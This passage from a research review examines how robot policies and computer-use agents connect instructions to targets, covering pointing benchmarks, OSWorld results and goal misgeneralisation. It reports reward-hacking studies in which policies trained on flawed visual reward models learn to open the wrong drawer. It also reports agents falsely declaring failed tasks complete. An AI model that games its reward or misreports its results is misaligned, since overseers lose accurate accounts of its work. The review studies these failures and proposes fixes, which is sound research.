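### Tests that would separate the explanations

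An instruction-swap test would be the most direct way to check the agents, and some existing experiments come close. Berman and colleagues wrote three new tasks for scenes from LIBERO-Goal. The trained policy MolmoAct never completed these tasks by itself. The team then let general models accept, change or replace MolmoAct's proposed movements, and only Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the new tasks. But on the familiar LIBERO tasks, every model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone, and Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled good proposals too often.

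Si and colleagues report more encouraging results on LIBERO-PRO, which tests robots with changed layouts, objects and goals. Astra used π0.5 as one of several tools, along with a program that outlines objects in pictures and ordinary functions for moving the arm. It succeeded in 94.0% of 200 attempts when it controlled these tools through code, and 83.0% when it called them one at a time. π0.5 alone had completed only 16.6% of LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with moved targets. The 16.6% covers different tasks from Astra's results, and Astra didn't have to use π0.5 for every grasp. Still, a general model seems able to choose the target and leave much of the movement to a policy that would have chosen badly by itself.

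Researchers could run the agents on RoboFollow to find out how much of this is grounding. An agent's intent would be easy to score, because its first target coordinates usually show which object it means to take, even if the gripper then misses. The agents and policies should get the same text and be tested on tasks whose movements the policies have learned. Researchers could then repeat the test with the agent's reasoning switched off and a strict limit on corrections. If the agent still went for the right object, neither extra reasoning nor extra corrections could explain its advantage.

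Testing for damage requires using the same model both to write robot programs and to control the arm as a VLA. A small open model would do, since Si and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to write robot programs. Training on 45 LIBERO-PRO examples raised its success on unseen tasks from 18.8% to 44.1%. Researchers could turn the same Qwen model into a VLA with ordinary demonstrations, then give both versions the same swapped instructions and moved objects. If both were asked for the blue mug and only the VLA went for the red one, the difference would have to come from the robot training or the way the model controls the arm, because both versions started from the same model. Having the trained VLA name its target before it moves would then help show whether it had lost the meaning of "blue mug" or had failed to act on it.

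## Can computer-use agents find and act on what the user's words refer to on a screen?

The general-purpose models that drive robots can also operate ordinary software, where movement is hardly an obstacle. A click lands at the point the agent specifies, whereas a robot's gripper can miss the handle it is reaching for. So if the agent clicks the wrong thing, it either chose the wrong target or gave the wrong position for the right one.

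### From a sentence to a point

GUI grounding means finding the point or region on a screen that an instruction refers to. It is a function of the screenshot *o* and the instruction *i*:

*g*(*o*, *i*) = (*x*, *y*) or (*x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁)

Two numbers give a point, and four give the opposite corners of a box.

Suppose someone tells an agent to "move the January invoice into the Paid folder". The screenshot is 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, and positions are measured from the top left corner. January's row runs from *x* = 240 to 620 and from *y* = 312 to 336, and February's row is directly below it. The Paid folder is in a sidebar, around (100, 512). An agent that drags from (430, 324) to (100, 512) does what the user asked. If it starts 16 pixels lower, at (430, 340), it files the February invoice as paid, which is a wrong-object failure like a robot picking up the wrong mug.

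*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this screen size and format for 1,500 test questions. A point is correct if it falls inside the target. A box is correct if it covers at least 90% of the target and at least 70% of the box lies on the target. If a phrase is 100 pixels wide, a box that starts 15 pixels too far to the right covers only 85% of it and fails. A box that extends slightly past the target on every side can still pass.

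Two models failed nearly every question because they used the wrong units. The prompt asked for pixels, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 along each side. The middle of January's row is at (420, 422) on that scale, but the same coordinates in pixels fall in May's row. When Sacco and colleagues converted the answers to pixels, Gemini's score rose from 3.1% to 78.1% and Qwen3.8 Max's rose from 2.8% to 55.4%. Both models had often found the right target, but their original coordinates would have sent the click somewhere else. This fault is easier to fix than that of a robot policy that reaches for a remembered place, because it takes only one line of arithmetic.

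### Lists, marks and pixels

Early agents didn't have to produce coordinates at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, who are a different group from the Zhangs who tested robots, describe how developers split the screen into separate elements and had the model choose one by its number. The elements came from the page's code or from the accessibility tree, a description of the screen that software provides for tools such as screen readers. For the invoices, the model might receive this list:

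```
[17] row "Invoice January"
[18] row "Invoice February"
[23] folder "Paid"
```

The model would answer with 17 and 23, and ordinary software would look up the positions of those elements. Another method draws the numbers onto the screenshot, so the model can also use each element's appearance and location. Both methods prevent the model from missing an element by a few pixels, but it can still choose the wrong number.

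An agent that works from a list of screen elements can act only on what the list contains, just as SayCan could use only the skills on its list. If a programmer never labelled an icon, it may appear only as "button". The list also has no entry for the gap between two words, the tip of an arrow in a diagram or the outline of a dog in a photograph. Coordinates can specify all of these and work in any program, which helps explain why most developers have moved to models that output coordinates from the screenshot.

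Agents can also bypass the screen. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent from Alibaba that mixes clicks with typed commands. Commands made up 41% of its actions on one set of desktop tasks and 55% on a harder set. A command that moves `invoice_january.pdf` into `Paid` identifies the file and folder by name, so the agent doesn't have to locate either on the screen. But if the file is called `scan_0412.pdf`, the agent still has to find out which scan is the January invoice.

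### When one model plans and another points

Some agents divide the work between two models. A large model reads the task and writes the next step in words, and a smaller one finds the place on the screen. Zhang and colleagues warn that the written step can lose information about position and context. Suppose every invoice has its own Delete button and the user wants to remove a duplicate from January. The large model may have identified the right row, but if it only writes "click the Delete button", the instruction fits a dozen buttons and the smaller model has no basis for choosing among them.

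Even a complete description can fail because of how the planner phrases it. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for 564 screen elements so that each element had four versions, and people checked that all four meant the same thing. Their own four-billion-parameter pointing model found 75.3% of the elements with at least one version but only 60.5% with every version. So for about one element in seven, success depended on which wording the model received.

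A single model that both plans and chooses where to click doesn't need a sentence describing the target. It can still decide on the right target and then click the wrong place, but it has the whole task available when it chooses where to click.

### How well models point

Three benchmarks are in common use. ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, in which the targets are tiny. OSWorld-G tests whether a model can recognise elements, match text, understand layout and make precise movements. UI-Vision covers 83 desktop applications. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the Qwen report of July 2026, and Shi and colleagues. All the scores were obtained without zooming in on the screenshot, and those for OSWorld-G are for a version with refined instructions.

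| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | – | – |
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27 billion parameters) | 76.6% | 78.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 68.9% | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| BiGrounder (4 billion parameters) | 66.6% | 69.5% | 46.6% |

Zhang and colleagues list a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 44.5% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The test settings may differ, but the improvement within one year is very large.

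Zhang and colleagues doubt that such scores measure pointing alone. To click on "the dodge tool icon" in Photoshop, a model has to know what that icon looks like, which many people don't. When they trained their own model further on screenshots of common software, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5% and its UI-Vision score from 15.8% to 29.7%. Its score fell from 44.4% to 36.5% on their own benchmark, CUActSpot, which also asks for dragging and drawing. They treat knowledge of particular programs as a confound, but knowing which icon the words stand for is part of grounding when a user asks for the dodge tool. Still, their result shows that a model can learn more names while getting worse at other kinds of pointing.

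They also tested whether better pointing scores lead to more finished work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 described each step in words and different models did the pointing. When GPT-5.4 did its own pointing, it completed 44.1% of the tasks. When GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a specialist model that scored 71.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, did the pointing instead, the completion rate was 37.7%. Presumably the OSWorld tasks needed kinds of pointing that ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test.

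PointerBench covers some of these. It has 500 questions each on spreadsheets, text and 100 professional applications:

| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| Best specialist, MVP-32B | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% |

The spreadsheet result is the best evidence on whether models rely on shortcuts. Sacco and colleagues scroll the sheet to different rows and columns, so a given cell has no fixed place on the screen. A model that had memorised where B14 usually is would fail, as π0.5 often did when somebody moved the milk. The leading models evidently find the cell in the current image.

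They can also handle relations between cells. Fable 5 correctly answered 98.3% of the questions that described a target relative to another cell or row. UI-Venus-2-9B, a strong specialist, otherwise points quite accurately but fails at relational grounding. It found at least 89% of the cells and headers, but only 3.0% of the targets described by their offset from another cell.

Targets within text are harder to find and much smaller, with a median area about that of a square 15 pixels wide. Fable 5 found 90.2% of words, 70.4% of single characters and 64.7% of cursor positions. None of the leading models got more than half right when they had to put the cursor directly before, after or between words. In professional software, Fable 5 found 92.9% of text targets and 71.1% of icons. A text label often contains the word used in the instruction, but a model has to know or guess what an icon means.

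Some models did much better when they reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, with the largest gain on spreadsheets. Sacco and colleagues' published results don't include GPT-6 Astra, and its high ScreenSpot-Pro score doesn't show how well it places a cursor.

### What the click does

A user who asks an agent to click something wants a particular effect, and checking whether the click lands in the box around the target measures that only indirectly. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, instead counted a click as correct if it had the same effect as clicking the intended target. They set up two working websites, a code-sharing site called Gitea and an online shop called Oscar. A program carried out each click, recorded what the click would have done and blocked any change to the site's data.

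They did this for three models that point well, each with seven or eight billion parameters. About one in five of the clicks that missed the box on Gitea, and one in three in the shop, had the right effect. For example, a product's photograph and title often open the same page, and clicking the words beside a checkbox ticks it. When a language model rewrote the instructions as tasks a user might give, 14.3% of the misses on Gitea and 34.8% of those in the shop had the right effect.

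Crediting these clicks raised accuracy by only about two points, since most clicks were already inside the box. But in 29 recent papers, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was just 1.15 points on ScreenSpot-v2, an older benchmark. Some model rankings may therefore depend on which of two equivalent links a model happens to click.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where clicking part of a target's box does nothing. On Gitea, 2.6% of targets had boxes in which at least a tenth of the area was inert. But the tested models rarely clicked these spots, and did so no more often than if they had clicked the exact centre of every box.

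Checking the immediate effect can mislead too. On one Gitea page, the Delete links for three labels all opened the same confirmation window, so the program treated the links as equivalent, although confirming would have deleted a different label in each case. A click can also hit the right target but fail to do what the user asked because of the state of the screen. If somebody asks an agent to turn on notifications that are already on, clicking the switch turns them off. Both the box and the comparison of effects would count this click as correct, since both assume the switch should be clicked.

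### Whole tasks

Testers can avoid that assumption by letting the agent finish and checking the result, as OSWorld does. XLANG Lab released the first version of OSWorld in April 2024, according to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The benchmark has 369 tasks (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Each task consists of an instruction, a saved copy of a virtual computer in its starting state, and a script that inspects the final state (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The saved computer is the scene *s*, and the script is somebody's attempt to write the success condition *G*(*i*, *s*) as a program.

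*OSWorld 2026* (Walker, 2026) gives an early best score of 12.2% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, the version revised in July 2025. The human figure comes from the original version, so the comparison is rough, but agents had clearly caught up with people on these tasks, which typically take a person only about two minutes each.

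XLANG Lab and its collaborators then built a much harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, to submit an expense claim, the agent has to read the company's guidelines, find the receipts in an email account and the charges in a bank account, and get the employee's personal details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask a simulated user before submitting.

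Scripts, and sometimes a model, check an average of about 27 points per task. The benchmark reports a binary score and a partial score. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, describes the binary score as the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of checks that pass. Opus 4.8 did best in the June 2026 results, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

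The two numbers together suggest that when the agent fails to complete a task, it usually isn't close to finishing. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the average partial score, so the other 79.4% of tasks contribute 34.2 points, which means they were about 43% complete on average.

OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a partial score, so it should be compared with the 54.8% rather than the 20.6%, and only loosely, because it covers a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists both scores for a run of GPT-5.6 Sol by Snorkel AI, a company that worked on the benchmark.

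| Model | Tasks | Completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | OSWorld 2.0 | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by Snorkel AI | OSWorld 2.0 | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by OpenAI | Offline subset | not given | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset | not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset | not given | 72.6% |

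The choice of score can change which model looks better. Qwen-UI-Agent completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial score was almost ten points lower.

Astra's completion rate is hard to estimate from its partial score. In Snorkel AI's run of GPT-5.6 Sol, unfinished tasks scored about 49% on average. If Astra's unfinished tasks had the same average, it completed about 46% of the subset; if they averaged 60%, it completed about 32%. Either rate would be a large improvement on June but would leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

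Agents do much worse on longer tasks. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take longer than 163 minutes. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* adds that allowing the leading agents more steps doesn't make them succeed at the longest tasks.

### Why the long tasks fail

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the agents' failures to losing track of constraints, missing information that arrives while they work, guessing when they should ask the user, and skipping the final check, rather than to basic clicking or coding. The agents also spend less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The benchmark's developers examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, and noted whether each agent reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. The agents were weakest where they had to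 infer something unstated, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting records or notice that the situation had changed.

Many of these are still failures to connect words with what they refer to. "The amount to claim" refers to a sum the agent has to work out from receipts, bank charges and perhaps an email that arrived ten minutes ago, not to a place on the screen. An agent can find the right field and still fail by typing the old amount into it.

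But the conclusion about clicking is a little too broad. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and files, so it had fewer chances to misclick. Opus 4.7, which used the screen more, had a partial score of 43.9% on tasks that need visual and spatial precision, slightly below its score on tasks that change midway. This gives little reason to think that precision is solved, although it doesn't show that poor precision caused the failures, because each task can involve several difficulties.

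Other researchers found that pointing was the main problem. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 nearly 200 tasks on a Windows computer. In the office tasks, the most important cause of failure was errors in carrying out actions at the right place. Errors were far more common in dragging and drawing than in simple clicks. Shi and colleagues compared pointing models on OSWorld, with GPT-4o planning every step. Success rates ranged from 15.2% with the weakest pointing model to 42.8% with their own.

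The balance also depends on the software. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label GPT-5.4-mini's failures, allowing several labels for each. On WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small targets, 70.0% of the failures involved a click that missed the intended target. On OSWorld, only 27.5% of the failures involved a missed click, while 82.6% involved misunderstanding the task or the next step. In 67.1% of the OSWorld failures, the agent needed something that wasn't visible, such as a command inside a closed menu.

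Choi and colleagues use "grounding error" only when the agent intended the right target and missed it. In one of their examples, the agent enters a formula in the column for total hours instead of the one for total earnings. If the agent had intended the wrong target, they would count the mistake as a misunderstanding of the task or the screen. Under the definition used here, that is also a grounding failure because the agent picked the wrong referent, so 27.5% understates how often grounding fails.

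These studies are compatible. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version pointed much less accurately than the best models do now, and this showed most when they had to drag, draw or hit small targets. As pointing improves and agents do more through code, more of the remaining failures come from misunderstanding which invoice, amount or version the user meant. Precise work inside text and images is probably an exception for now.

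### Screens and rooms

Screens have several advantages over rooms for an agent that follows instructions. Much of what they show is labelled. The Paid folder has the word "Paid" next to it, and the page's code may repeat it, while a red mug rarely has "red mug" printed on it. The agent can also read the exact state of many things. A command can list which files are in a folder, whereas a robot has to estimate from pictures how far a mug is from a plate. Many actions on a screen can be undone, and a developer can restore a virtual computer to its starting state as often as necessary. Alibaba's team trained its agent with roughly 10,000 simulated environments running at once.

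Screens are harder in other ways. A spreadsheet may contain thousands of cells that differ only in position and content, while few kitchen tables hold more than a few similar mugs. One click can replace everything in view. Much of what matters is hidden in menus, other windows or settings, and even visible things can be ambiguous. Alibaba's team reviewed the failures of Qwen 3.7 Plus on real phones and found that misreading the screen was the most common cause, at 24.7%. The model often mistook the grey hint in an empty search box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. Pop-ups caused another 18.2%.

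Some actions on a screen are also harder to reverse than most things a robot arm does on a table. An agent can move an invoice back out of the Paid folder, but it can't reliably recall an email or a payment. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a project as instructed and exposed a secret access key in one of the project's files. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't protect the key if someone had already copied it.

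A script that checks the final state exactly can still misjudge whether the agent did what the user asked. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only that the route passes through the right places, an agent that returns driving directions gets full marks.

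## How does a grounding error become a wrong goal?

A grading script that is missing a line to check the mode of travel may accept driving directions in place of a walking route. This error does limited harm if people only use the script to grade finished agents. But if developers train an agent on the script's scores, driving directions earn full marks every time, and the agent can permanently learn to treat them as meeting its goal.

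If a robot occasionally confuses the red mug with the blue one, a better camera and more training should make that mistake rarer. But if it reliably goes for the red mug whatever its owner asks for, it has a wrong goal, and a steadier arm will only make it deliver the wrong mug more often.

### Telling a mistake from a goal

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents operate a simulated robot through its ordinary control software. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 had to put the alphabet soup and the cream cheese in a basket. It looked closely at a tomato can near the front, mistook it for the soup, and never inspected the blue soup can behind a milk carton. It then put the tomato can and the cheese in the basket, checked that both were inside, and reported that it was done.

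This is a wrong-object failure, but nothing suggests that the agent's goal was to get tomatoes. The same agent succeeded in 97% to 98% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO's object tasks, so it would probably have found the soup with one more photograph.

An agent can also have the right goal and fail to reach it. *ICLWorld* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a demonstrated colour order. It answered a question about the rule correctly and started with the right block, but couldn't finish. Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests it could tell the result was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task complete in 56% of its failed runs. A false report of success is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misread the final picture or misunderstood what would count as success.

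A wrong goal produces a more regular pattern. The system reaches the same wrong outcome from many starting positions, corrects its course on the way, and stops when it arrives. In the earlier notation, its executions keep ending in *Ĝ*, the set of outcomes its behaviour is directed towards, which is not the *G* that the speaker meant. "Goal" here doesn't imply desires or conscious plans. π0.5 showed at least the first part of this pattern on LIBERO-CF, where it did the old task far more often than the requested one.

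### When the scene and the instruction always agree

When each scene in the demonstrations comes with only one instruction, a policy that follows the instruction and a policy that ignores it and does the task demonstrated in that scene get the same imitation loss, even though the data contain no mistakes. If the policy learns to ignore the instruction, this is goal misgeneralisation, because the training objective was correct but the policy learned a different goal that led to the same behaviour during training.

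Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin, so it had kept its skill but was using it to pursue the wrong goal.

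Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it lost points.

Like these agents, the robot policies were trained on data that fitted two rules equally well, and they carried out the unintended one with some competence. Similar remedies help both. Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in some of the training levels, and Fang and colleagues got π0.5 to do alternative tasks far more often by adding two demonstrations of each.

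But many of the robots' "goals" are much cruder than that of the CoinRun agent, which could reach the end of levels it had never seen. If a policy is pursuing the red mug, its arm should follow the mug when somebody moves it. Most of the policies that Zhang and colleagues tested kept reaching for the target's old position instead. These policies had learned to go to a place on the table, which is a wrong goal only in a weak sense, and "memorised movement" may describe it better.

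Another difference is that the CoinRun agent had no input stating its goal, while a language-conditioned policy receives the correct goal in words at every step. This should make the robot's problem easier, since the network only has to use information it already receives.

A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the policy was capable of doing what was asked, and some policies may have failed new tasks just because they lacked the skill. Pathway-Separated Guidance improved π0.5's results, which suggests that π0.5 often had the skill. The method didn't help π0, so it is harder to justify calling that policy's failures goal misgeneralisation.

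### Scoring a robot from pictures

A wrong goal can also come from the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a simulator, a script can compute the score from the exact positions of objects. Such scripts don't exist for most real kitchens, so developers increasingly use a visual reward model, which uses images to score how well an attempt fulfils an instruction. If the scores are wrong, so is the training objective, an error called goal misspecification.

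Early versions computed the reward by comparing vectors. RoboCLIP (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) encoded a video of the robot's attempt and scored it by its similarity to a written description or a demonstration video. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP's similarity score for an image and a sentence as the reward. This was enough to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel or do the splits. Using the same reward for tidying a table would be riskier, because CLIP has trouble telling which colour belongs to which object.

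Later systems use a generative VLM to judge the robot's attempt. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes RoboReward as a version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on robot data to grade a video from 1 to 5. Robometer, also from 2026, learned partly from comparisons between attempts. It uses an instruction and frames from a video to estimate how much progress the robot has made and how likely it is to have succeeded.

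Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check whether it scores successes higher than failures and whether the robot succeeds more often after training on it. A reward model can pass both checks even if the policy trained on it learns to act on the wrong object.

### Training a robot to open a drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CriticHack* with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

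Luo and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, and failed in some other way in 68.7%. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 practice attempts per run. Some copies learned from Robometer's estimate of success, others from RoboReward's grade, and a comparison group from the simulator's exact measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

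| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +15.7 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | +14.7 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +5.0 points |

The last column is larger because it includes attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, which count as successes.

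Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures to 25.0%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss this second increase, which appeared in all five Robometer runs and all three RoboReward runs. With the true completion signal, the same task, policy and training method produced more successes without this side effect, so the fault must lie in the reward models' scores.

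In this experiment, only the reward model is given the instruction "open the middle drawer", so the policy can't have misinterpreted it. The policy learned what the reward model's scores encouraged, which was closer to "open a drawer".

In a second study with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training. The robot became better at opening drawers, including the wrong one, and most of the new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Over five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

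The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after completion training. The difference in wrong-drawer failures has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points. But all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer at least 9 times in 40 trials, while the three completion policies did so at most 5 times each.

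### Why success and failure rise together

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. In a standard version, training looks for the probabilities *p*(τ) of executions τ that maximise

Σ *p*(τ) *r*(τ) − β Σ *p*(τ) log [*p*(τ)/*p*₀(τ)]

The first sum is the average score. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting probabilities *p*₀(τ), and β sets the price of moving. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each *p*(τ) to zero, with a constant *c* to make the probabilities add up to 1:

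*r*(τ) − β log [*p*(τ)/*p*₀(τ)] − β − *c* = 0

Solving for *p*(τ) gives

*p*(τ) = *p*₀(τ) exp(*r*(τ)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* again makes everything add up to 1. The best policy therefore takes the starting behaviour and multiplies the probability of each execution by exp(*r*/β).

Suppose that opening either drawer scores 0.6, any other failure scores 0.2, and β is 0.4. With the starting rates from the drawer experiment, the calculation is:

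| Outcome | Starting rate | Score | exp(score/0.4) | Rate × factor | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 77.1 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 63.2 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 113.3 | 45% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while clumsy failures become less common. Wrong-drawer failures increase because their score is above the average, which is about 0.33 here, even if the right drawer scores higher. If the reward model scored them 0.2 like any other failure, the new rates would be about 36% successes, 11% wrong-drawer failures and 53% clumsy failures, so successes would increase and wrong-drawer failures would decrease.

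These scores are only illustrative, but they are close to Robometer's averages for the starting policy: 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. The choice of β is arbitrary, so the close match with the measured rates of 27% and 25% proves little. Luo and colleagues made a stricter comparison by choosing β to match the rise in Robometer's average score during training. The formula then predicts that successes rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For the small change under true completion, it predicts a fall of 2.5 points, but they measured a rise of 1.9. Some error is to be expected, because the formula only reweights what the starting policy already did, and training also produces new behaviour.

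More training makes the problem worse. As β approaches zero in the example, other failures disappear, and the robot opens the right drawer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time. If the wrong drawer scored even slightly higher than the right one, the robot would eventually open the wrong one every time. Something similar happened in a simpler experiment, where training could only choose which of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to feed the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

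### How an accurate reward model hides the error

Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts, with an AUROC of .850. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give .5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

But most of the failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failed attempts, 352 were other failures, in which the robot typically made little progress, and only 72 were wrong-drawer failures. Robometer scored .914 at telling successes from other failures and .539 at telling them from wrong-drawer failures, which is hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

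(352/424) × .914 + (72/424) × .539 ≈ .850

A reward model that can't distinguish the two drawers can therefore appear accurate if the robot is clumsy enough. As training removes the failures that are easy to detect, the cases the reward model can't score reliably make up a larger share of those that remain.

To test whether Robometer used the name of the drawer, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero, so Robometer responds to the type of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher. Both models seem to have grounded "open" and "drawer" but not the word that specifies which drawer.

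Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" does not isolate the part that depends on the requested drawer. When Luo and colleagues tried this, the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

### Predicting which cube the robot will take

Luo and colleagues tested their explanation by making predictions before training, because it is easy to fit an explanation to results that are already known. Their second task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly selected a cube by its position and made little use of its colour, because half of its demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked.

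Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training with a decoy of nearly the same red as the target would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in the favoured position, but not if the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase when training also included a blue decoy.

All three predictions held. With the decoy in the favoured position, Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, whereas training on the true outcome eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training also eliminated them, and success reached 88% and 84%. Anyone who tested only those two arrangements would have concluded that Robometer was an excellent reward model for this task.

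The prediction requires a judgement about which outcomes compete. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so the rule predicted an increase in these failures only if their score exceeded the overall average. In stacking, taking the decoy mainly replaced taking the target, so the comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. When the cubes swapped places, decoy stacks still scored about 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34, so the drawer rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues fixed the comparison before training, so they didn't choose it to fit the result. But someone with a new task would have to work out which outcomes compete, which may be difficult for a robot with many possible errors.

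The check takes little effort compared with training. A developer runs one batch of attempts with the starting policy, labels the failures, and checks whether wrong-object failures score higher than competing outcomes. The batches in Luo and colleagues' studies had 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. The prediction matched the result in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training.

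### Putting the other objects back

To fix this, they propose removing whatever score an attempt earned by moving objects the instruction didn't name. After each simulated attempt, they went back to the moment of each of the eight frames that Robometer uses, returned the unnamed objects to their initial positions, left the robot and the named objects as they were, and took a new picture. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new pictures showed the upper drawer where it started and the middle one still closed. Robometer then scored the new pictures.

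With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. These changes were almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

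Taking new pictures without resetting the objects didn't help, so the benefit came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25. Before that training, the policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no labels of success or failure, but somebody still has to tell the software which objects the instruction names, which is the part Robometer got wrong. A programmer can easily do this for "open the middle drawer", but identifying the objects would be most of the difficulty in "put away whatever the children left out".

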